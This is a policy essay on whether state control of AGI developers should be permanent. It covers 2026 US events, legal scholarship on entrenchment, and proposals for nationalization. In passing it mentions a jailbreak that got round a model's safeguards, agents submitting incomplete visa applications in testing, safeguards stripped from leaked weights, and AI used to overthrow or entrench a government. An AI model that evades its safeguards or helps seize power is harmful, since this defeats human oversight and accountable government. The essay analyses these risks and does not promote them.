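# Whether irreversible state control over AGI developers would be desirable

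## State control of AGI developers and where it stands in 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are among the handful of companies trying to build it. Private shareholders own these companies, and until recently their managers decided largely on their own what to train and release. Governments now want a say in those decisions, and some politicians and writers want the state to take the companies over.

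Whether a government should take control of AGI developers is a separate question from whether that control should ever end, and people can answer the two in any combination. Someone might accept a takeover in an emergency but want the companies returned to their owners afterward. Someone else might think the takeover a blunder, but believe that selling the results back to private shareholders ten years later would be a worse one. The evidence also differs, because the decision to take control depends largely on whether the companies or the officials would be more careful now, while the decision to give it up depends on who will be running the government by then and what the models will be able to do. Nobody knows either of those things today.

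Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Controlling an AI company therefore largely means controlling these files, and a government that returned a company to its owners could keep a copy. A decisive capability is one that would let its holder overpower other states or escape the legal checks of its own. Examples would include a system that could switch off a rival's air defences, or one that let a president govern without the officials who might refuse an illegal order.

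AI companies have begun to treat some models as too dangerous to sell in the ordinary way. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, that decision already conceded the central premise behind state control, that some capabilities matter too much to be released as ordinary products. That seems right, though a company can accept the premise and still think it is the best custodian of those capabilities.

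### Forms of control

Nationalization, the transfer of a company's ownership to the state, is only one of the things a government can do. Roughly from the lightest to the heaviest:

1. Reporting: the developer decides what to build and release, and has to tell the government about it.
2. Pre-release review: officials examine a model before the public gets it and, if the review is binding, decide whether it comes out.
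3. Compelled contracts: the government decides what the developer must supply to it and on what terms, and the developer decides the rest.
4. Equity stakes: the managers decide, and the government votes its shares like any other shareholder.
5. Ownership: the government appoints the managers and through them decides what the company builds, releases or withholds.
6. State monopoly: the government also decides whether anyone outside its own project may build such models at all.

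The order is approximate. A binding review gives officials far more power over a model than a five per cent shareholding does, and reporting alone gives them information but no power to decide. The United States has tried or discussed nearly everything on the list in 2026, mostly in improvised, partial forms.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The sharpest dispute so far has been about contracts. Anthropic had put Claude into classified government systems and supported lawful national-security work with two exceptions: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted on being allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. According to a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems and designate the company a "supply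 chain risk", a label no American company had ever received. He said it also threatened to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the federal government direct private industry for national defence.

The last two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as too risky to buy and the other treats it as essential. A contract imposed under the act would have been compelled in the full sense. Two Democratic senators, Warren and Kim, objected at once. Their *Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* argued that Congress had passed the law to mobilize the country's resources for emergencies and national security, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was proposing something else.

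The department went ahead with the designation, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the company would sue. He also said that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, so most customers could carry on as before.

*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes how the courts have since split. Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In August a district court found his action unlawful under one, which requires the company to have a bad motive, because Anthropic had none. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority read that act as requiring only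 a reasonable judgment that a risk exists. The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms of use. One judge dissented, reading the 2018 act as requiring malice too.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

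Excluding a developer from government business is a fairly weak form of control, since Anthropic loses a customer but keeps its safeguards. The reasoning of the September ruling could affect other developers, though. If a developer's ability to refuse is enough to make it a security risk, then any developer that reserves a right to refuse can lose the government's business.

### Who decides on a release

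President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. The Trump administration has been more interested in getting access to the models themselves. In late May 2026 it pulled back a draft executive order on frontier models (the most capable ones), and in June it issued a slightly modified version. According to The Cairo Review, the order rejects any licence or compulsory clearance. It sets up a voluntary 30-day channel through which a company can give the government access to a model before release, with classified testing and confidentiality protections.

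This may not be fully voluntary in practice. Several AI executives reportedly now believe that officials expect early access and continuous consultation about big launches, regardless of what the order requires.

In the same month, the government went beyond examining models and directed a temporary restriction on access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the government believed it had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, but had given no evidence or specifics. Public reporting suggests that Amazon Web Services, which sells computing power for running such models, had alerted officials. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify a broad restriction.

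This was the closest that any event in 2026 came to state control in the strict sense, in which a government decides what a developer may release without owning any of it. It is hard to identify the rule officials were applying. Cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised the decision together, and The Cairo Review expects the lack of a clear rule to produce demands for new powers. The same essay describes a likely path in which the government first gains more visibility, then sets conditions on training and release, and then introduces classified work and government priority over computing capacity. Ownership would come only after a crisis or the failure of the earlier steps. Events that could speed up this process include a model passing a widely recognised danger threshold, officials learning about a major training run too late, the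 military becoming dependent on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

Seizing an AGI developer outright would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property, liability and constitutional law that no court could settle quickly. These large obstacles make lighter forms of state control likely to grow, but they don't rule out seizure, because governments in a crisis have often acted first and litigated afterwards.

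### Equity stakes and the word "nationalization"

On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take direct equity stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said. Lichtenberg (2026), who quotes the remark in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, read it as endorsing a case that Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, had made days earlier. Under a proposed "Public Wealth Fund", OpenAI would donate shares to the government. Sanders wanted to go further and Anthropic was staying out, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

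By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that US sovereign funds hold five per cent of each leading AI company, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. The idea was less unusual than it would have been a few years earlier, because the administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

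A holding of that size gives the public a share of the profits but the government very little say, and the companies' managers would still choose what to train. More awkwardly, the government would be a shareholder, a regulator and a large customer at once, so it would earn more when the companies it reviews sell more.

Full state ownership has been mentioned in Washington, but the idea remains mostly undeveloped. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The Cairo Review treats this as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate policy.

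A government can influence a company without using legal powers. In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on, said it would not bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned over a scandal. The board reversed its decision within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Nvidia is not an AGI developer, but if a president can influence who runs one of the world's most valuable companies, he can presumably do the same at a smaller one.

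### From the September accord to December

On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to safety principles. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk (2026). An executive order issued the same day adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy.

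The Force has 120 days to report to Trump. If that period began on the day of the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. According to the Hindustan Times, it is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The reported charter also proposes considering whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Clayton has publicly argued for something similar. MeriTalk reports that, as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, he cited an episode in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing.

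The American AI policy body is considering the first and lightest form of control. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. The Justice Department added its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a unit aimed at foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI. It was not set up to direct AI developers.

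Calls for stronger state control have come from the companies themselves. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, lists what he suggested to Congress: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside the companies, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor, and government authority to block training or releases. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. If enacted, Amodei's proposals would turn the June order's voluntary channel into a binding review.

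David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups can't. The objection partly applies to the audits and assessments, which are fixed costs. It applies less to a power to block the most capable models, since only a few very rich companies can train them. Sacks is one of the Super Intelligence Force's outside participants, so the February report may well reflect his view.

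Congress had passed none of this by the start of December. Trahan was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Lau and colleagues note that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which makes some kind of statute more likely, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

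### China

China's government controls its AI companies more closely than the US government does, though it owns no larger a share of them. It exercises this control through model registration, security reviews, procurement, the allocation of computing power and Communist Party channels, an approach The Cairo Review calls "state steering". Beijing could seize a leading company more easily than Washington could, but it has less need to, and a seizure might drive away the engineers who make the company valuable.

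### How long the measures last

All of the American measures can be reversed. A later president can revoke the June order, as Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office. The Pentagon can withdraw its designation of Anthropic, or a court can strike it down. A sovereign fund can sell its shares, and the companies can leave the accord, though doing so would displease the president.

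Other proposals are designed to last. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a ban would apply to everyone, but it would not settle who should control the AI that already exists. Nationalization would give that control to the state. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs must not hold, and it is hard to see when the state could ever give AI back under that argument.

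## What makes state control irreversible

A usable definition of irreversible state control has to leave open whether irreversibility is good or bad. A law that keeps AGI in government hands forever looks like a safeguard to people who fear the companies and like a trap to people who fear the government. Other fields also use the word for both dangers and goals. Climate scientists use it to warn about the loss of a species, and diplomats who negotiate over nuclear weapons want disarmament to be irreversible.

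A useful definition of irreversible control also has to exclude some cases. Any loss is irreversible in a sense, as Sunstein (2010) notes in *Irreversibility*, because time runs only one way. A company that spends five years under state control never gets those years back. Sunstein describes two narrower meanings. One concerns option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more, and the other concerns losses so distinctive that nothing could replace them. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each only describes a change or also judges it. What governments do to companies is rarely irreversible in the thermodynamic or medical sense. Someone could nearly always undo it at some cost, so the useful question is how high that cost would be.

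### Cost, time and consent

Researchers on nuclear disarmament have thought hard about how to measure irreversibility, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that this makes irreversibility impossible, so it makes little sense to demand it or make it a priority.

Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023), in *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, treat irreversibility as a scale, on which a step is more irreversible if a state would need more time and resources to undo it. Diluting a stock of highly enriched uranium is more irreversible than locking it in a sealed store, though either puts the stock out of use. They also distinguish the irreversibility of a single step from that of a whole programme. A sealed store is easy to reopen, but if the state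 has also dismantled its centrifuges and removed the plant that turns uranium into metal, making a bomb again becomes slow and expensive.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. Disarmament is relatively easy to reverse if a state has dismantled its warheads but kept the components, and much harder if it has given up both the weapons and the means of making them. He regards "total" irreversibility as unattainable, because a sufficiently determined government could probably rearm, so a disarmament plan can only aim for an "adequate" degree.

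Cost and time mostly measure how hard it would be for a state to give up control of AI companies once it had decided to. But that decision may require the agreement of several people inside the country, including some who would lose by it. Even a quick, free reversal can be blocked if one person whose approval is required refuses. So the definition needs a third quantity, the number of parties who must consent, with more weight on those who have reasons to refuse.

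State control of an AGI developer is more irreversible when ending it would take more money and effort, take longer, or require the agreement of a larger number of reluctant parties. It is completely irreversible when nobody could end it, or when ending it would be so difficult and slow that nobody would try. The June executive order is almost fully reversible, because a president can revoke it alone.

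How long a change must last to count as irreversible depends on the subject. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 papers that made substantive use of the idea and found that about three-quarters never defined it. It distinguishes changes that are irreversible relative to some timescale from those that are categorically irreversible, such as extinction. Two influential climate papers in the review contrast a political horizon of less than a century with an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The relevant horizon for AI may be much shorter than either. If a country's lead in AI lasts two years and ending state control takes ten, the control is effectively permanent for anyone who wanted to use that lead differently.

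### Legal barriers

Law makes state control harder to end mainly by increasing the number of people who must agree to end it. American courts and scholars have long held that Congress cannot pass a statute that later Congresses are unable to repeal, so a later Congress could undo an ordinary law nationalizing the AI companies. A constitutional amendment would be harder to undo because repealing it takes another amendment, which normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. A few rules are even harder to change. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) cites the guarantee that no state will lose its equal vote in the Senate, which it treats as unamendable.

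Constitutional protections are weaker than they look, because judges and officials can change what the text means without changing its words. Levinson and Sachs consider this the most important way the American constitution has changed. They also point out that a policy can be nearly impossible to remove even if no law protects it.

### Staff, computers and secrets

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule give the example of a legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park permanently. It may not pass an unrepealable law, so it replaces the park's concrete paths with gravel. A later legislature can allow bicycles again, but it has to pay for new paths first.

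A government that took over an AI company would make the takeover harder to reverse, perhaps without meaning to. Some researchers would leave for other work or other countries, and those who stayed would get security clearances and could no longer tell a private employer what they knew. If officials merged several companies' data centres into one secure network, separating them again would be a large engineering project. Models trained on intelligence reports would be especially hard to return, because their weights might reveal secrets. Even if the government wanted to give the company back, it could not safely hand over these models and would have to train replacements.

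No government has yet taken over an AGI developer, so this is all extrapolation. The closest evidence again comes from nuclear weapons. Ritchie describes a weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. If the connections between these parts break but the parts survive, a state can rebuild the programme fairly easily. Rebuilding is very hard once the parts are gone. Skills tend to be lost without anyone noticing, because much of what weapons engineers know comes from practice and has never been written down. When they retire, their successors have to work it out again.

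Private AI research could decline after a state takeover, much as the US nuclear weapons establishment began to in the 1990s. The government intended to keep a large arsenal, but senior officials lost interest in it after the Soviet collapse. Nuclear work stopped being a good career in the armed services, and the Pentagon folded its nuclear agency into a new one with three other main missions. Critics complained of "structural disarmament", and the government had to step in to stop the decline. If, ten years after a takeover, no one outside the government had trained a large model, no ban would be needed to keep private developers from returning.

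The nuclear comparison probably overstates, in one respect, how hard it would be to rebuild a private industry. A trained model is a file, so its capabilities aren't lost when people retire or forget. Companies in other countries would presumably still be training models too, and some of their engineers could be hired. Rebuilding might be very expensive but take only a few years.

### Entrenchment

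Money and patience can overcome the practical obstacles to ending state control, but they may not help if people in power want it to continue. Political scientists and lawyers call this problem entrenchment. Levinson and Sachs define it, loosely, as making political change more difficult than it otherwise would or should be. A policy is entrenched when it would survive even if a majority wanted it gone. Levinson and Sachs insist that lasting a long time is not enough. Laws against murder have lasted because people still want them, so people don't think of them as entrenched.

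Levinson and Sachs's main example is Social Security, the American pension programme that Franklin Roosevelt created. No legal rule protects it from repeal. Roosevelt designed it so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it, and it turned retired people, who had not been a powerful group, into one of the best-organized lobbies in the country. Levinson and Sachs allow that the programme may simply have stayed popular, in which case it isn't entrenched. It can be hard to tell, even over decades, whether a policy survives because people want it or because it has become too difficult to repeal.

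They describe three ways of entrenching something without touching the formal rules, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI:

- Policies can strengthen friends and weaken opponents. A state AGI project would pay contractors, employees and the districts where they live, all of whom would defend it. It would also remove the companies that had the strongest motive to lobby for its end.
- They can change who belongs to the political community. If private AI researchers emigrate after a takeover, they mostly stop lobbying and eventually stop voting.
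- They can move the decision somewhere else. Congress might give a classified board the power to say when private development is safe again, and the board's members would have to vote themselves out of a job.

State control can become irreversible without anyone having bad motives. Levinson and Sachs stress that constitutions also entrench rules, often for good reasons such as protecting rights from a panicky majority.

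One suggestion is to call state control entrenched if it would survive a current majority's wish to end it, or if it is harder to end than it was to set up. Suppose a president took over the AI companies by emergency order, which would take one signature. If Congress passed a statute to end that control and the president vetoed it, opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto, so the control would survive even if 60 per cent of each chamber voted against it. By either test, the takeover would be entrenched against Congress. The next election could still end it, since a new president could cancel the order on the first day in office.

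The definition takes voters' preferences as given, regardless of what shaped them. This gap matters more for AI than for pensions. If a government used its AI to persuade the public to support state control, that control would count as popular rather than irreversible under this definition.

### Owners, custody and office-holders

"Irreversible state control" can mean at least three things: private owners might never again be allowed to hold AGI, the state might keep custody of the models forever, or the particular people in charge might never leave office. Levinson and Sachs distinguish policies from the politicians who make them, and note that parties often entrench themselves in office to protect their policies. If AGI provides a decisive capability, state custody could also entrench the politicians, since whoever has custody could use the models to stay in office.

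The exclusion of private owners, permanent state ownership, and a leader's hold on power can each occur without the others. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligent AI would shut out private owners without giving the state a system to control. A government could run its own AGI project permanently while companies ran theirs. And a president could cling to office without the state owning any AI company.

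Someone can consistently want private owners excluded forever and officials replaced regularly. Ackerman's comparison of AI to a weapon of mass destruction is an argument about who should not own it. The comparison doesn't require any particular president, general or agency head to keep the job, and a person who accepted it could also want elections on schedule, fixed terms for the project's directors, and courts able to remove them. A state or group of states has to enforce the exclusion, but the power to forbid private AGI is much smaller than the power that comes from possessing AGI, and both are compatible with a change of government.

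Permanent state control is a different class of danger from temporary control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the word "existential" for disasters from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies a similar test to the loss of human influence to AI, which becomes permanent when no realistic means of restoring that influence remains. Under this test, people can delegate authority without losing it permanently as long as they keep the right to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The same conditions work reasonably well for authority handed to officials. State control might meet all three for a century, and a dictator might meet none of them in the first year, so irreversibility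 doesn't depend on how long control lasts.

### Four test cases

Suppose Congress nationalizes the AI companies through an ordinary statute in 2028 and the law is still in force in 2100. Repeal would have required a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the president's signature. Whether the control was reversible depends on why the law survived, not on its text. If nobody tried to repeal it because most people were content, the control was reversible all along. If majorities repeatedly tried and contractors stopped them, it was entrenched and, on the definition here, fairly irreversible.

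A constitutional ban on private AGI would have very broad consent, and it may look permanent, but it would not count as entrenched if that means being harder to undo than to set up, because an amendment is as hard to pass as to repeal. Americans have repealed one before. The states ratified the prohibition of alcohol in 1919 and its repeal in 1933. A ban on private AGI would probably be weakened by disputes over its wording before it was repealed, because lawyers would argue about whether a given model was AGI and whether a contractor running a government model was private. The ban would also rule out only private ownership, leaving open whether the state built AGI itself and who would be in charge if it did.

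Suppose the government dissolved the companies, paid off the shareholders and absorbed the staff, and thirty years have passed. In one sense reversal is now impossible, because the former owners no longer exist to take the companies back. This is Sunstein's distinctive loss, the loss of a particular organisation that no payment can recreate. But the state could still sell the project to new investors, split it up or allow competitors. The old ownership is gone for good, but ending the exclusion of private owners in general would be slow and expensive, not impossible. The consent requirement may have become harder to meet, however, because the people most likely to demand a sale went out of business decades ago.

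*Published model weights.* If a developer or a thief posted a powerful model's weights on the internet, no one would have a list of who made copies, and an order to delete them would work only on people willing to obey it. No budget, delay or supermajority would bring the weights back, so this is the only one of the four cases that is irreversible in the categorical sense. The harm may shrink as defences improve, and a government could try to restrict the computing power that large models need, but the copies would still exist.

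Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and this works against state control. A government with exclusive custody of a model can give it up at any time or lose it through a leak, but nobody can restore it once the weights are public. A government that returns a company to private owners might also keep a copy of the model. Muti, Christopher and Stott want inspectors to check, before nuclear disarmament begins, that a state cannot hold back an undeclared stockpile of weapons or material. Model weights are far easier to hide than uranium, so the state's custody could continue after private ownership returns.

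## The argument that decisive capabilities should never return to private hands

Several authors have made parts of the case for never giving AI back to private owners. Put together, the parts form an argument with four premises:

1. Some AI capabilities would let whoever holds them overpower a state or kill people on a mass scale.
2. Private holders answer to their owners, not to the public.
3. The danger does not lapse with time.
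4. Nobody can undo a hand-back once the weights have spread or the company has become strong enough to resist.

Therefore, once the state has taken control, it should keep it permanently.

The first two premises support only a takeover that could end with the emergency. A permanent one is justified only if the danger never passes, or if returning the capabilities to private hands would be too hard to reverse to be worth the risk. Even then, the argument assumes that the state will always be a safer holder than a company, which none of the four premises establishes.

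The argument also treats a dangerous capability and the company that built it as the same thing. The danger comes from what a model can do, but a government would seize the whole company, including its payroll, its sales department and ordinary products such as a chatbot that helps people write cover letters. Someone could accept every premise and still want most of the company returned to private owners.

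### Four proposals and how long each would last

Ackerman, who called AI a weapon of mass destruction in his October column, uses the most absolute language. Many readers took the column for a bailout proposal, so three days later he corrected them in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He guessed they had France in mind, which paid heavily for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. The owners of AI companies, he wrote, "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He called the matter a "sovereignty question" and named the Defense Production Act as the means.

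*How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay in Ackerman's newsletter, Forever Wars, describes how the government could gain control of the AI companies. Ackerman expected the AI bubble to burst and the companies to ask for public money. The government could then set contract prices so low that they nearly amounted to confiscation, or put the companies into receivership. Outright seizure would be harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and a year later Congress declined to renew the part of the Defense Production Act that let presidents requisition property. Ackerman suggested that Congress restore it, and that adding justices to the Court, or threatening to, might overcome the steel ruling.

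Ackerman takes his most important premise from the industry. AI executives say that their technology is vital to national security, and he replies that in that case it is too important to leave to a few billionaires, since only the state has comparable power. His argument doesn't require him to believe them, and in the 2026 pieces he wonders whether the labs are building an extinction machine, committing ordinary fraud, or both. If it is fraud, his objection to oligarchs would survive, but there would be no decisive capability for the state to control. He admits in the earlier essay that he has no full programme. His appeal to sovereignty sets no time limit, so permanent state control follows fairly naturally, but that is an inference from his reasoning.

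In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) make a very different case. They would have the government step in only if investors gave up on the companies, which they think could happen because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones. The government would then split the companies in two. Research would go to something like the national laboratories, and the data centres would become local or regional utilities with regulated charges. Staff would get civil-service pay, but those unhappy with it could look for work at "any remaining private labs", so the state would not have a monopoly.

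Schneier and Sanders regard AGI as a fanciful goal, so their argument doesn't involve a decisive capability either. They want public models because private ones serve advertisers and shareholders. They don't ask for those models to stay public permanently. Their objection to the profit motive would still count against selling the models later, but it wouldn't be based on danger.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, put a decisive capability at the centre of his case. In chapter IV, "The Project", of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he forecast that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, that the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and that Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Kannegieter (2024) wrote that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.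 The labs have not merged so far. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies, but he counts equity stakes, dependence on government contracts and national-security vetoes as nationalization that has already begun.

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction, though he clearly thinks the alternatives are worse. He also describes what would happen afterward, which is unusual. The government would permanently control military uses of superintelligence, while companies would pursue civilian uses privately once "the initial peril" had passed. His model is Boeing, which built bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. Today it can sell stealth fighters only to the government, but it sells passenger jets freely.

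The most restrictive of the four is the consortium proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). It would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would be forbidden to train a model using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (a trillion trillion calculations). Cloud companies would block larger runs, and member states would track chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed out. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would remain legal. The consortium's researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones and move on only if these proved safe. They would also sign agreements not to do similar work elsewhere after leaving.

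Hausenloy and colleagues set no end date for the monopoly and describe no way for private developers to return. However, *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals that includes the same consortium, would allow innovation to proceed once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe. That makes the monopoly conditional, although some of the people judging safety might well also be running the monopoly.

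### Weber's monopoly on force

Ackerman's appeal to sovereignty reflects an old idea. In a 1919 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the one community that claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within its territory. Others, such as bodyguards, may use force only as far as the state permits.

Weber was describing what states claim, which doesn't settle what a government ought to own. But if a company held a capability that could overpower the government, the government could not uphold its claim to a monopoly on force, and in Weber's terms the country would be starting to lose its state. Anyone who wants a state at all therefore has a reason to prevent this, and that reason doesn't weaken with time.

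Weber's monopoly covers the use of force, not everything that might contribute to it, so it is hard to extend to a general-purpose technology like AI. Private companies make rifles, explosives and fighter aircraft, and few people think the state must own the steelworks because tanks contain steel. Most of what a language model does has less to do with force than steel does. It is also unclear which AI capabilities would count as force. Switching off a country's air defences probably would, but persuading its voters would not, even though persuasion might bring down a government faster.

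The libertarian magazine Reason raised a version of this objection against Senator Sanders, who wants a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares that would give the government board seats and the power to block decisions. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a state monopoly on violence does not give a president any right to people's "production or profits". This seems a fair answer to a claim on profits, but it doesn't address a product that could defeat the police.

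Weber's idea that the state holds a monopoly on legitimate force supports a permanent power to license. A state can let companies build AI and still decide who may use it as a weapon, without owning the companies or their AI. But licensing works for bodyguards because the police can disarm one who loses the licence. If a company could overpower the police, the state could not enforce the licence, so it would have to hold the capability itself or make sure that nobody did. Weber's argument therefore applies fairly well to decisive capabilities but hardly at all to other AI.

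### Civilian uses

Most of what AI companies sell has nothing to do with overpowering anyone, and one of Aschenbrenner's critics bases an objection on this. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that AGI may turn out to be "intelligence on tap", which thousands of industries would combine with their own equipment and knowledge to make different products. A government could then keep its military secrets without controlling the whole industry. In the critic's view, most military technologies work this way and the atomic bomb is the exception.

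Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of goals such as safety, security and jobs. If so, similar calls about AI are weak evidence that it needs state control. But people were right to call for state control of at least one earlier technology, nuclear weapons.

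Civilian AI is hard to separate from military AI because the same model can serve both purposes. Steel has to be made into a tank before it is a weapon, but a model good enough to find the flaws in a bank's software is probably already good enough to help someone break into the bank. Companies separate the uses by putting safeguards around a model, which is roughly how Anthropic can sell a public version of Mythos 5. This fails once the weights are public. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them.

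This is a good reply to the objection, but it means the state needs to control only who holds the weights. The state could still let private companies sell guarded access to the model, which is enough for most civilian uses.

The claim that AI could overpower a state is no longer far-fetched, but it is still a forecast, because nobody has shown that any present model could do it. AISI reports that two models it tested in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. But the simulated networks AISI uses to test long attacks have no active defenders, while real governments have many.

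### Whether states are more accountable

The premise about owners is true but limited. Shareholders and founders, not the public, choose who runs a company. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a private lab with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and he doubts that a company's internal rules would prevent it. He notes that special governance structures at AI labs collapsed when first tested. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

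States are imperfectly accountable too. Outsiders still can't identify the rule behind the June restriction on Claude Fable 5, and a classified AGI project would be harder to inspect. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four futures for AI governance. It rates a US national project as a low risk for misuse by rogue actors but a high risk for "bad lock-in", such as a stable authoritarian regime. It rates a future of lightly regulated private companies as a high risk for misuse and a middling one for lock-in. These are two researchers' judgments and not measurements, but neither researcher has any sympathy for the companies, and on their ratings a national project carries less risk of misuse and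 more risk of lock-in.

Aschenbrenner replies that constitutions, courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for hundreds of years. The United States military could already seize power if it wanted to, and Americans don't guard against this by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals. This argument is strong for the present but weaker for a future in which a government's AI can do the work of the people who might have refused. That possibility is the core of the case against permanent control.

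Even if states are more accountable than private holders today, the argument holds only if they always will be. Private holders could become more accountable, for instance if a statute gave the public seats on their boards or let courts remove their managers, and states could become less accountable. Either change could reverse the comparison used to justify a permanent rule.

### The moving frontier

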